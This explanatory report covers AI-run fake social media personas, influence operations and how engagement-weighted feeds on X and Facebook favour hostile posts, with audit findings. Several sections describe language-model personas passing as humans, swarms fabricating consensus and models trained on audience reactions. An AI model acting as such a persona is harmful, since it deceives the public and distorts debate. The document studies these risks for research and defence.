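# AI-run social media personas, engagement signals and their effect on public debate

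## What the claim says and how to break it into testable parts

A synthetic persona is a social media account that its owner passes off as a person, although a machine-learning system generates all or most of its identity and posts. Such accounts became practical once language models could hold an ordinary online conversation. Some researchers now warn that these accounts are changing public debate, or soon will, and that the danger grows when owners adjust them according to what draws shares, replies and anger. The warning combines an old worry about propagandists using false names with critics' newer complaint that social media feeds reward quarrels.

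*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the fullest statements of the claim. Schroeder and colleagues describe "swarms" of AI-controlled accounts that keep a lasting identity and memory, work towards a shared goal while varying their tone, adapt as people respond, need little human oversight and can operate across several platforms. Much of the harm they foresee comes from fabricated consensus, a false appearance that many independent people agree. People adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think more than to evidence, so a hundred accounts run by one operator can influence a reader as a hundred independent people would. Much of this is forecast. Schroeder and colleagues call their routes to harm "conditional claims" and write only that swarms "may" come to optimise themselves.

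### The basic terms

The operator is the person or organisation that runs synthetic personas. An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. An engagement signal is any reaction to a post that the platform records, such as a like, a reply, a share, a click or the time a reader spends looking at the post.

A recent case shows the difference between the operator and the persona. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes a group that wrote to ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese and asked for posts in English and Chinese, posing as Americans from various backgrounds. The campaign opposed building data centres in the United States. The invented Americans were the personas, and the operator was probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company, working for provincial-level government.

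People can run an influence operation without synthetic personas by writing the posts themselves, and some synthetic personas are built for other purposes. Doshi, Novacic and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Social Bots*, built several for a demonstration at the University of Southern California. They gave a language model a description of a fictional character, about a hundred words long, and had it read recent posts on a private server before replying. Students spent twenty minutes discussing an invented ballot measure with, typically, five of these characters and five members of the research team. The students failed to pick out the bots. Earlier political bots were easier to spot because they mostly reposted fixed messages, which anyone could see by scrolling through their history.

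The words "all or most" in the definition allow for some human help. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on the risks in Africa, rates mixed campaigns of people and machines as more likely than fully autonomous ones, because an effective operation still depends on people with local ties. However, The Jerusalem Post, summarising a New York Times investigation, reported in September 2026 that US officials had seen AI agents handle every stage of a campaign, from opening the accounts to coordinating the message. Both kinds count as synthetic here if AI produces most of the content. Some cases are borderline, such as the network that *Stolen Faces* (Steel et al., 2026) traced on TikTok and Instagram, which used the faces of real influencers, with artificial voices and redrawn lips, to deliver scripts that AI had often written.

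### Where the idea came from

People ran the accounts in the best-known precedent. The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, operated hundreds of accounts in the names of invented Americans before and after the 2016 presidential election. According to the US Justice Department's 2018 indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, more than eighty employees worked on the American project by July 2016. The writers, whom the company called "specialists", worked day and night shifts to suit American time zones, and the company circulated lists of US holidays so that they could post accordingly.

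Prosecutors quote an instruction to the agency's staff to create "political intensity" by supporting radical groups and dissatisfied users. The agency's groups organised two rallies in New York for 12 November 2016, four days after the election, one in support of Donald Trump and one against him. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2019), in *Senate Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan Report on Russia’s Use of Social Media*, found that the agency worked for Trump and against Hillary Clinton, but that most of its activity focused on existing tensions over issues such as race, immigration and gun rights. This work took wages and time, and Schroeder and colleagues use the case to illustrate the limits of a human workforce, which can write only so many posts and try only so many variations. They argue that language models loosen those limits.

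The other origin is a short story, "Sort by Controversial", which the blogger Scott Alexander published in October 2018. The title refers to a feature of Reddit, a discussion site where users vote posts up or down, that lists the most disputed posts first. In Alexander (2021), an authorised audio version, the narrator explains that his company trained a network to predict which posts would be controversial and tested it on an archive of 1.7 billion comments. The program then begins to write its own statements. In an extract printed by the culture site Boing Boing, the programmers disagree over one of these statements, which concerns a dull question of software design. Two of them think the idea so obviously sensible that the company must already be doing it, the other two think it idiotic, and within minutes all four are fighting. Readers adopted the story's name for such statements, and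 *Scissors Statements*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, defines them as statements selected to cause incendiary disagreement.

The story is fiction, so it is not evidence that anyone has built such a machine or could. Researchers have studied the task it starts from, though. In *Something's Brewing!*, Hessel and Lee (2019) tried to predict which Reddit posts would prove controversial, meaning that they drew many favourable and many unfavourable reactions. They used the text of each post and the shape of the first few comments beneath it. Predicting which existing posts will split a forum is much easier than composing a sentence that will split anybody. Hessel and Lee also stress that controversy depends on the community, so a post that divides one forum may not divide another. The story's all-purpose weapon would have to work across communities despite these differences.

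### Three feedback loops

People who say that engagement "drives" synthetic personas may mean any of three processes. Each produces more of whatever got reactions, but the three processes change different things.

In the ranking loop, a platform changes who sees a post. It records reactions, uses them to predict what each reader will react to next, puts those posts near the top, and records the reactions that follow. Suppose two neighbours post about a new cycle lane, one listing the dates of the roadworks and the other calling cyclists parasites. If the insult gets forty replies in an hour, most of them furious, and the platform treats replies as a sign of interest, it shows the insult to more people, who add more replies. This happens without either neighbour learning anything or changing their post. The loop works the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the posts.

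In the operator loop, whoever runs the accounts uses the results to decide what the accounts do next. The Internet Research Agency did this by hand. Prosecutors allege that it tracked likes, comments, reposts and changes in audience size, kept reports on individual posts, and gave its specialists feedback on how to improve. It also judged posts by their political content. In September 2016 an internal reviewer criticised the specialist who ran a Facebook group called "Secured Borders" because too few of its posts attacked Clinton. An operator with a political aim may well accept less engagement to pursue that aim.

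Software can take over the reviewer's job. Schroeder and colleagues imagine swarms that run millions of small A/B tests, in which different readers get different versions of a message and the swarm keeps the more successful one. The model itself often need not change, even if it appears to be learning, because a program can keep a tally of past results and add it to the model's instructions. Without the tally, the model would lose what it appeared to have learned.

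Training a language model further on audience reactions changes its weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, on which its behaviour depends. El and Zou (2025) did this on a small scale in *Moloch's Bargain*. Their model wrote two social media posts about the same news article, and twenty simulated readers, each a language model playing a character, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou trained the model on the majority's choice, repeated the process over about a thousand articles, and tested the result on articles it had not seen. A model trained this way writes differently even when nobody shows it engagement figures. No human judged the posts, and the experiment tested what such training does to a model, not whether any operator uses it. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues had already noted in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) that it was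 unknown whether propagandists would gain more from models adapted for persuasion than from general ones.

If a platform went back to showing the newest posts first, it would break the ranking loop, but an operator could still count likes and adjust. An operator who rents a finished chatbot can run the operator loop from the first day. The training loop, however, requires access to a model's weights, which the makers of open models provide, and some skill in using them.

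The loops also affect one another. On a ranked platform, only people who are shown a post can react to it. An operator who studies those reactions therefore learns partly what readers like and partly what the ranking promotes, and cannot separate the two from the reaction figures alone. A model trained on the same figures would also learn a mixture of both.

### Five questions

The claim that synthetic personas, guided by engagement, are changing public debate breaks into five questions that researchers can investigate separately:

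1. Do ranked feeds show people more hostile posts than a feed without such ranking would?
2. Does that change what readers feel or believe?
3. Does training a language model on reactions change what it writes?
4. Do such accounts exist outside the laboratory, and do real people see them?
5. Do they change opinion, or the debate itself?

Answering one or two of these questions does not settle the rest. A feed can fill up with insults without making its readers more hostile. People who linger over such posts may have been angry already, and many of the replies counted as engagement may be rebukes. Testing whether the feed affects its readers requires changing some people's feeds, leaving other people's alone, and comparing the two groups afterwards.

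Results about human readers do not carry over to models. A model trained on people's reactions learns whatever those people reward, which might be contempt for one audience and jokes or a clear summary for another. Even a firm finding that such training makes a model more inflammatory would show only what an operator could build. Students in Los Angeles mistook chatbots for classmates, but that also shows only what is possible. An operator may not train a model if an ordinary prompt already produces good enough posts.

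Whether an account exists, whether people notice it, and whether it persuades them are separate questions. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) compared posts that one operation had generated in the same batch. Some drew tens of thousands of views and others almost none, so OpenAI concluded that the use of AI probably did not decide the outcome. Steel's network collected 22.1 million views in about three months, but that figure measures only exposure, not how many viewers believed what they heard, already agreed, or scrolled on. DiResta (2026) makes the same distinction in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, writing that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion remains in question. The Russian accounts of 2016 reached a large audience, yet the research that Schroeder and colleagues cite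 found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

It can be just as easy to read too much into a "no" on one part of the claim. A persona in a group chat, where no algorithm orders the messages, might still persuade someone. An operator whose model was never trained on likes might still flood a comment section. If feeds turned out not to favour hostility, the part of the claim about engagement would be weaker, but the part about fake personas would depend on other evidence.

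The last question combines two, whether people's opinions change and whether public debate changes, since the second can happen without the first. Schroeder and colleagues describe how large amounts of AI-generated abuse could drive a journalist or a politician out of public life without changing anyone's opinion. They also expect suspicion itself to do damage, as people begin to dismiss real opponents as bots.

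Something close to that happened in October 2026, after Ukrainian drones struck data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company. Posts on X announced that Russian-run accounts had fallen silent in political communities across the West, including those around the German party AfD. Six of the most shared posts drew 6.3 million views in total, an audience they could have reached without any false accounts taking part. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, an analysis by a company that maps online networks, traced the most cited chart to a count of web-crawler traffic, which came mostly from Yandex's own search engine and was unrelated to social media accounts. In the AfD communities, Graphika counted 40,365 posts on the Sunday in question and 42,040 a week earlier. That was a drop of 4%, and the Sunday count had recently changed by as much as 38%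 from one week to the next.

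## How a feed turns replies, shares and likes into a ranking

Under engagement-based ranking, a platform orders posts by the reactions it expects from the person looking at them. Most large platforms rank this way, and several, including Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, switched to it from chronological order or another rule. They have a commercial motive, because people use a chronological feed less. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, collects the public figures. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a mostly chronological feed in 2020, their time on the platform fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter had kept one group of users on chronological order since 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a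 day.

### From a few thousand posts to one feed

Twitter, which became X in 2023, published part of its code that year and described how it works in three stages. The blog post *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* quotes this description. The software gathers candidate posts, ranks them with a machine-learning model, and then removes some, such as posts from accounts the reader has blocked. X's current system has the same outline. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walkthrough of the code X released in August 2026, gives the numbers for that system.

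When a reader opens X's main feed, "For You", the software collects a few thousand candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the reader follows. A model called Phoenix picks the others from accounts the reader doesn't follow, as likely matches for the reader's past behaviour.

Phoenix then makes about sixty predictions for each post. It estimates how likely the reader is to like the post, reply to it, copy its link, follow its author, mute the author or report it, and how many seconds they will spend looking at it. The estimates depend on the reader, so a post about parking charges might get a high reply estimate for someone who argues about parking every week and a very low one for someone who never comments.

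The software multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

Reactions the company wants more of have positive weights. Signs of annoyance, such as mutes and reports, have negative ones.

X adjusts the total before it sorts the posts. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, so that one busy account cannot fill the screen. Posts from accounts the reader does not follow keep 75% of their score. The software can also lift one little-seen post, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth place. It selects fifty posts, checks them against X's visibility rules and shows thirty-five. The rules are stricter for readers who do not follow the author, so X may hide a post from them and still show it to followers.

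People choose the weights without an agreed method. Platforms want the combination that keeps users coming back for longest, but Cunningham and colleagues note that testing many combinations would take a great number of large, long experiments. Workshop participants reported that reactions which take effort, such as a long comment, tend to matter more for keeping users than quick ones, which is one reason to give a reply more weight than a like. JOPR found another reason in X's own code comments. People reply to posts far less often than they like them, so the estimated chance of a reply is usually tiny and needs a larger weight to affect the score.

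### A worked example

The 2023 release included weights for Twitter's main ranking model, which predicted ten kinds of reaction, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a third-party tool based on the code, lists weights of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's CSMaP research centre, notes that a repost, then called a retweet, had twice the weight of a like. *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, from Landian News, gives a weight of −74 for negative feedback, such as telling Twitter that a post is not interesting, and −369 for a report.

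Take the roadworks dates and the insult from the cycle-lane example, and suppose the model predicts these chances for one reader:

| Reaction | Weight | Calm post: chance | Calm post: points | Insult: chance | Insult: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 5% | 0.025 | 3% | 0.015 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 0.068 | 3% | 0.405 |
| Total before complaints | | | 0.10 | | 0.43 |
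| Negative feedback | −74 | 0% | 0 | 0.3% | −0.222 |
| Score | | | 0.10 | | 0.21 |

The insult scores higher even though the reader is less likely to like it, and nearly all its points come from the expected reply. The calculation doesn't measure hostility, so a reply that cheers the insult on adds as much as one that calls it disgraceful. It does penalize complaints heavily. A 0.3% chance of a complaint halves the insult's score, and at about 0.44% the two posts would tie.

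These chances are invented, so the example cannot show that Twitter usually put insults first. A real insult might rank low because it bored most readers or annoyed enough of them. The table also leaves out most of the ten reactions, including a reply that the post's author then answers, which had a weight of 75. The example shows only that a formula that doesn't reward hostility itself can still rank a hostile post above others if it draws replies and few complaints.

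The ranking formula weights the chance that a particular reader will reply to a post and does not count the replies the post already has. CSMaP wrote that a reply was worth 27 retweets, and Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) repeated the figure. The published weights give 13.5 retweets, or 27 likes, but even the corrected figure is misleading because it treats predicted chances as counts. JOPR corrects a similar claim about the 2026 weights, that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports from a group of accounts do not each subtract a fixed number of points from a post, although they might still affect it through the model's training or through moderation.

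### How Facebook changed its weights

Facebook had raised the value of comments and shares several years earlier. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", chiefly exchanges between friends and family. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, based on internal documents disclosed by former employee Frances Haugen, that a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment earned thirty.

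Starting in 2017, Facebook counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes, according to The Washington Post, which used the same documents. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic language or low-quality news. Facebook reduced the angry face's weight in steps and set it to zero in September 2020.

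Ranking posts by predicted comments and shares caused similar problems. In 2021 Facebook stopped using these predictions to promote political posts. Cunningham and colleagues cite this change along with other internal findings, including a survey that asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. The posts with the widest reach did worse than average. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they did not like it.

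An operator could profit from the ranking without seeing its weights. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. They mainly copied posts that had already drawn a lot of engagement.

### What X publishes and what it withholds

X released new ranking code on 20 January 2026, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) quotes Elon Musk, X's owner, promising to repeat the release every four weeks. Outsiders learned less about the weights from this first release than from the 2023 one. Engadget reported that X left them out "for security reasons". X also withheld the trained model and its training data. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social media platforms at the University of Graz, told Engadget that researchers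 had the code to run the algorithm but lacked the model it runs on.

The 2023 formula already used predicted likes and replies, although Lazzaroni also described the older system as adding up real ones. X has since changed how it makes these predictions. The 2023 system used hundreds of hand-designed features, and *X just open sourced its algorithm*, a commentary on the May 2026 release, quotes X as saying it removed every one of them. In their place X uses a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, which its developers adapted from the Grok-1 language model, according to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026). It learns from past behaviour which posts draw which reactions. If insults have reliably drawn replies from a certain sort of reader, it can learn to predict more such replies without anyone writing a rule about insults, so reading the code would not reveal the pattern.

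X finally published the weights on 13 August 2026, in a release that made the public code 10 to 15 times larger. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes Keith Coleman, X's head of product, as expecting people to be "fairly shocked" by how much it contained. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, cites a Business Insider analysis that found copying a post's link had a weight of 20. Replies, quotes and private shares had about 5, a follow 4, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. Mick, an X user who goes through each release with an AI model's help, gives −43.2 as the August weight for "not interested" in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*.

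With these weights, the calm post about the cycle lane now ranks above the insult. The calm post scores 0.06, while the insult scores 0.175 before complaints are counted and about 0.045 after. This assumes that the 0.3% chance of negative feedback becomes a 0.3% chance of "not interested", which makes the comparison rough because X now scores mutes and blocks separately. The order can flip back when the author and the reader follow each other. According to JOPR, X can then raise the reply weight for original posts from 5 to 20, which puts the insult ahead by about 0.50 to 0.14.

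X's formula now also includes the time a reader is predicted to spend looking at a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* had praised the 2023 version because it apparently gave no credit when a reader merely paused on a post while scrolling. The paper argued that rewarding pauses promotes trashy posts that people cannot help staring at but would never share. By August 2026 each predicted second of viewing had a small weight of 0.004, so it would take 125 seconds to add as much to a post's score as a like predicted with certainty.

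Outsiders still lack the most informative part of the system, the trained values of the live Phoenix model. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the August code, lists these values among the omissions, together with the prompts for the system that classifies posts, several severity thresholds and the method for building each reader's history. Researchers can therefore see the weights in the worked example, including the 5 points X gives a predicted reply, but not the chances, so they can't tell which posts Phoenix predicts people will reply to.

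The weights go out of date quickly. In October Musk announced two changes that Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* described as a move away from relying primarily on likes, reposts and replies. By December, in Mick's reading, the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had moved to −55.72. X had also begun labelling posts that fish for replies, and according to its documentation such posts earn no points for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that this penalty was active, because one switch is missing from the public code. X had built another measure, which it calls "negativity", but left it switched off. It would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post drew more than seven reposts for every hundred likes, or far more link clicks than usual.

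### Why charged posts draw reactions

Giving replies a heavy weight helps hostile posts only if they get more replies than other posts. Most of the well-known research measures shares instead, because shares are easy to count and spread a post further. Reply and share counts can differ, since people may be more willing to reply to a post they despise than to share it.

Brady and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional, such as "greed" or "shame", was associated with about 20% more retweets, mostly from people on the same political side as the tweet's author.

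Later studies have given this result mixed support. In *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) compared the number of moral-emotional words in a tweet with a deliberately meaningless measure, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appeared. The words predicted retweets no better than the letters did. With hundreds of thousands of tweets, almost any feature of the text may correlate with sharing, so a statistically significant link proves little. Cunningham and colleagues report that a meta-analysis by Brady and Van Bavel in the same year found a smaller effect, 12% more shares per word. The effect may well be positive, but the original 20% looks too high as a general figure.

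Mentioning the opposing side seems to predict sharing more strongly than moral-emotional language does. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, studied about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news organisations and members of Congress. People shared posts about the opposing side about twice as often as posts about their own. Each additional word referring to the opposing side, such as an opposing politician's name, was associated with a 67% increase in the odds of a share. This association was about 6.7 times as strong as the one for moral-emotional words and 4.8 times as strong as the one for negative language. On Facebook, such words were also the best predictor of angry reactions. The accounts in this sample belong to professionals with a stake in partisan conflict, so the figures may not hold for ordinary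 users or non-political posts.

Later studies by other teams found similar results, with some qualifications. Mercadante, Tracy and Götz found that words about the political out-group, moral outrage and negative emotion were among the strongest correlates of shares and likes for US senators' tweets in 2022. De León and Trilling looked at Mexican front-page news on Facebook in 2021. Angry reactions had the strongest link with resharing. A rise of two standard deviations in them (the standard deviation is the usual spread of a measure) went with 21% more reshares. "Love", "sad" and "wow" reactions also went with increases of at least 10%, so strong feeling of most kinds seems to have helped.

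Why people react this way is less settled. Milli and colleagues discuss one proposal, from a later paper by Brady's group, that people have a built-in bias towards learning from information that is prestigious, moral, emotional or about their own group. Such a bias would have helped people get along in a community, and a ranking that predicts reactions would reflect it. Another reason is that an insult is easier to reply to than, for example, a list of roadworks dates, which gives readers little to say.

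People also learn from the reactions to their posts. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady and colleagues (2021) followed 7,331 Twitter users through 12.7 million tweets and used a trained classifier to detect outrage. Users tended to express more outrage the day after their outraged tweets drew more likes and shares than usual. The effect was small, a rise of about 2 to 3% when feedback was twice the usual level. Users in politically extreme networks expressed more outrage to begin with and responded less to the feedback.

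The same team ran two experiments with 240 participants in total, using a mock version of Twitter in which the researchers decided which posts got likes. Participants who received likes for outrage came to choose outraged posts more often. Because the researchers controlled the likes, this is evidence of cause and effect, although choosing posts in a short experiment is very different from arguing for years under one's own name. The result also shows that likes can increase outrage in a feed by changing what people write, even if the platform never reorders posts.

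The studies of retweets and shares are purely correlational, so they cannot show what a ranking adds. Someone who chooses to follow angry commentators will see and share angry posts however the feed is ordered. Most of these studies do not account for whom people follow, as Milli and colleagues point out, so they may be measuring readers' tastes rather than the ranking's effect. The share counts also partly reflect what the ranking had already promoted. To separate these influences, Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked feed with the newest posts from accounts each participant followed. The ranked feed contained more anger and hostility towards the other political side.

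## How to measure whether a feed favours hostile and emotional posts

An audit tests a ranking system from outside by examining the posts it delivers. The auditor chooses a baseline, collects the ranked feed and the baseline feed for the same person at the same time, labels the posts in both, and compares them. The timing matters because what people post changes by the hour. If the ranked feed came from election night and the baseline from a quiet Sunday, the ranked feed would probably contain more angry posts however the system ranked them.

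### Amplification and the choice of baseline

Amplification is how much more of a kind of post a ranked feed shows than a stated baseline does. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, express it as a percentage:

amplification = (share of the ranked feed ÷ share of the baseline feed − 1) × 100%

If 12 of every 100 ranked posts are insults, compared with 8 of every 100 baseline posts, the ranking amplifies insults by 50%. A rise from 2 to 3 in 100 is also 50%, but a reader would barely notice it, so the percentage means little without the starting share.

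Most audits of Twitter and X compare the feed with a chronological baseline, the newest posts from the accounts a person follows, which takes that person's choices into account. This baseline isn't neutral, because accounts that post more often take up more of it. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a modelling paper, treats an account's visibility in such a feed as strictly proportional to how much it posts.

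The choice of baseline can reverse the result of an audit. Suppose a reader follows a news agency that posts 80 times a day, with no insults, and four friends who each post five times a day, with two insults among the five. Insults make up 8% of the chronological feed, so a ranked feed in which they make up 16% amplifies them by 100%. If the baseline instead gives each of the five accounts an equal share of the feed, the friends fill four-fifths of it and insults make up 32%. Against that baseline, the same ranked feed has an amplification of −50%.

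Real chronological feeds contain many posts from news outlets. In the feeds that Milli and colleagues collected, Reuters and The New York Times appeared most often among the newest posts, more than 500 times each. The New York Times appeared only 135 times in the ranked feeds. Chronological feeds may therefore be calmer partly because they contain more headlines.

Studies that use other baselines measure different things. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Twitter researchers used a control group of nearly two million daily users whom the company had randomly assigned to a chronological feed. The ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied, but this result concerned the posts' politics, not their tone. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) compared what left-leaning and right-leaning test accounts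 saw on X with what politically balanced ones saw. This comparison can show how the ranking differs between readers, but it would miss hostility added to everyone's feed, because the balanced accounts would see it too.

The best baseline for measuring the ranking step alone would be the pool of candidate posts that the software selects from. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) puts this pool at about 1,700 posts in the code X released in 2025. Readers see only the posts the software selects, so an outside auditor cannot collect the rest.

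The auditor also has to decide what to count. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) assigned real users to either Twitter's chronological feed or its ranked one and counted links to news sites. News made up 3.26% of posts in the chronological feed and 0.94% in the ranked feed, and the chronological feed's news sources were more extreme. By this measure, the ranked feed was more moderate. It could still have been full of angry posts, because most of those posts may not link to news sites. Milli and colleagues also found fewer links in ranked feeds, about 11 per 100 posts compared with about 40 in chronological feeds.

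### What Twitter's ranking added in 2023

Milli and colleagues collected their data between 11 and 27 February 2023 and published the final version of their paper in March 2025. They recruited 806 American Twitter users through a crowd-working site. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten posts of the ranked feed while covering the screen, so nobody read them in advance. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from accounts the participant followed. On average, two or three posts appeared in both sets. People could take part up to four times, which produced 1,730 pairs of feeds.

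Participants then answered questions about every post, with the two feeds shuffled together. They rated how angry, anxious, sad or happy the author seemed and how the post made them feel. If a post was political, they also recorded which way it leaned, whether it attacked the other side, and whether it changed how they felt about people on the left and right. GPT-4 labelled the posts separately, with broadly similar results. Milli and colleagues had registered 26 outcomes in advance. With that many tests, about one would probably look significant by chance, but every significant result survived a correction for this.

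| Outcome | Newest posts | Ranked feed | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Partisanship (0 to 2) | 0.15 | 0.20 | +0.24 |
| Posts showing out-group animosity | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side (−2 to 2) | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side (−2 to 2) | 0.06 | 0.07 | +0.08 |

Out-group animosity is hostility towards the opposing political side, and Milli and colleagues counted it whichever side a post's author was on. They measured the effect in standard deviations (SD) across participants' chronological feeds, so 0.24 SD means that the ranking moved the average feed by about a quarter of the usual difference between one person's feed and another's. The ranking added roughly one hostile post for every 32 shown, an amplification of about 36%.

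Anger rose most, from 18% of the newest posts to 26% of the ranked ones. Among political posts alone, the figures were 52% and 62%. The two feeds contained similar numbers of political posts, so the ranking did not produce the extra anger simply by showing more politics.

The effect on readers was smaller. About 34% of political posts in the chronological feed left readers feeling worse about the other side, compared with 38% in the ranked feed. Most posts didn't change how readers felt about the other side. Participants answered straight after reading each post, so these figures don't measure whether the feeling lasted.

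The ranking also did not lower the share of political posts that participants saw from the other side. Right-leaning posts made up 8% of the political posts in left-leaning participants' chronological feeds and 16% in their ranked feeds. For right-leaning participants, the share from the left was 21% in both feeds. Some of the added hostility therefore came from opponents attacking the participant's own side.

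### Whether readers wanted these posts

The ranking might reflect what people want more precisely than a list of followed accounts does. For example, someone might follow a columnist mainly for the angry columns. To test this, Milli and colleagues asked participants, for each post, whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

Across all posts, participants slightly preferred the ranked feed, by 0.06 SD. But they rated its political posts 0.18 SD lower than those in the chronological feed, and they did not want 22% of them, compared with 16% in the chronological feed. The ranking therefore chose political posts somewhat worse than recency did, although participants still wanted 56% of the ones it chose. People may also be reluctant to admit that they enjoy arguments.

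Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a similar mismatch without asking about individual posts. In September and October 2024 they collected feeds from 715 American X users, chosen to match the population on ethnicity, gender and party. They used posts from the accounts each person followed as a baseline. A language model rated how strongly each post expressed nineteen basic values, such as tradition or caring, and the researchers compared the values the ranking promoted with those the person professed. Posts from followed accounts matched people's own values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The correlation for the values the ranking promoted was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though the Republican figure was slightly positive in a repeat of the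 study.

Replies may explain part of this. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched less well, and Democrats tended to reply to posts that conflicted with their values. A ranking that gives replies a heavy weight could therefore show people more of what they object to. The evidence is thin, since the analysis of personal reactions covers 961 reactions from 149 people, and 6.8% of those reactions were replies. Epstein and colleagues present the mechanism as a theory that still needs to be tested in an experiment.

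Milli and colleagues also built an alternative feed from participants' survey answers. For each participant, they pooled the roughly twenty posts that person had rated, scored each post 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and out-group animosity than Twitter's ranked feed.

Nearly all of the drop in animosity came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and the feed showed fewer posts of any kind by political opponents. Participants had, in effect, chosen posts they agreed with, and this feed did not significantly improve their feelings about the other side compared with the ranked feed. When Milli and colleagues instead broke ties in favour of posts without animosity, hostility fell sharply and the feed did not tilt further towards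 the reader's own side. These alternative feeds were simulated from a small pool of posts, about half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. A platform choosing from thousands of posts might find more civil ones by opponents.

### Which accounts gained

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed the same feeds by account. They matched the 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones and counted how many of these participants each account reached. Accounts that posted more agitating material, meaning posts that stir up conflict, reached more people in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Accounts that posted more about politics reached fewer, as did verified government and business accounts.

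Right-leaning accounts gained reach overall, but this advantage disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for posting style, verification and whether Elon Musk had replied to or reposted the account. Left-leaning accounts still lost some reach compared with neutral ones. These are correlations, and the agitation labels came from a language model whose labels matched a human check of 200 posts only fairly well.

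Posts by Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 participants and in the ranked feeds of 179. During the study, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had installed code to boost his posts, which he denied. His account was a noticeable part of what the audit measured, and another platform, or Twitter a year later, might have no comparable account.

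### Volunteers, scripts and language-model agents

Milli's and Epstein's participants were volunteers with browser extensions. The main advantage of this method is that their feeds reflect years of real use. However, people who install a researcher's software for money are not typical. Milli's sample was younger than Twitter's users generally, and 77% of it leaned left. Volunteers are also expensive, at $10 for each half-hour survey in this case, and an auditor cannot change a single trait, such as their age, to see how the platform responds.

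Scripted test accounts solve that problem. A program follows fixed rules, such as watching every video with a certain hashtag, and records what the platform recommends next. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and Aldahoul, 2025) reports 323 experiments of this kind. The accounts were located in three states and viewed about 394,000 videos between April and November 2024. TikTok's recommendations leaned Republican even after the researchers allowed for likes, shares and follower numbers, and most of the imbalance came from videos attacking the opposing party.

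The weakness of scripts is that they may not behave enough like people to trigger the personalisation the auditor wants to study. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) first had its accounts passively watch large numbers of partisan videos, but this produced no meaningful political tailoring.

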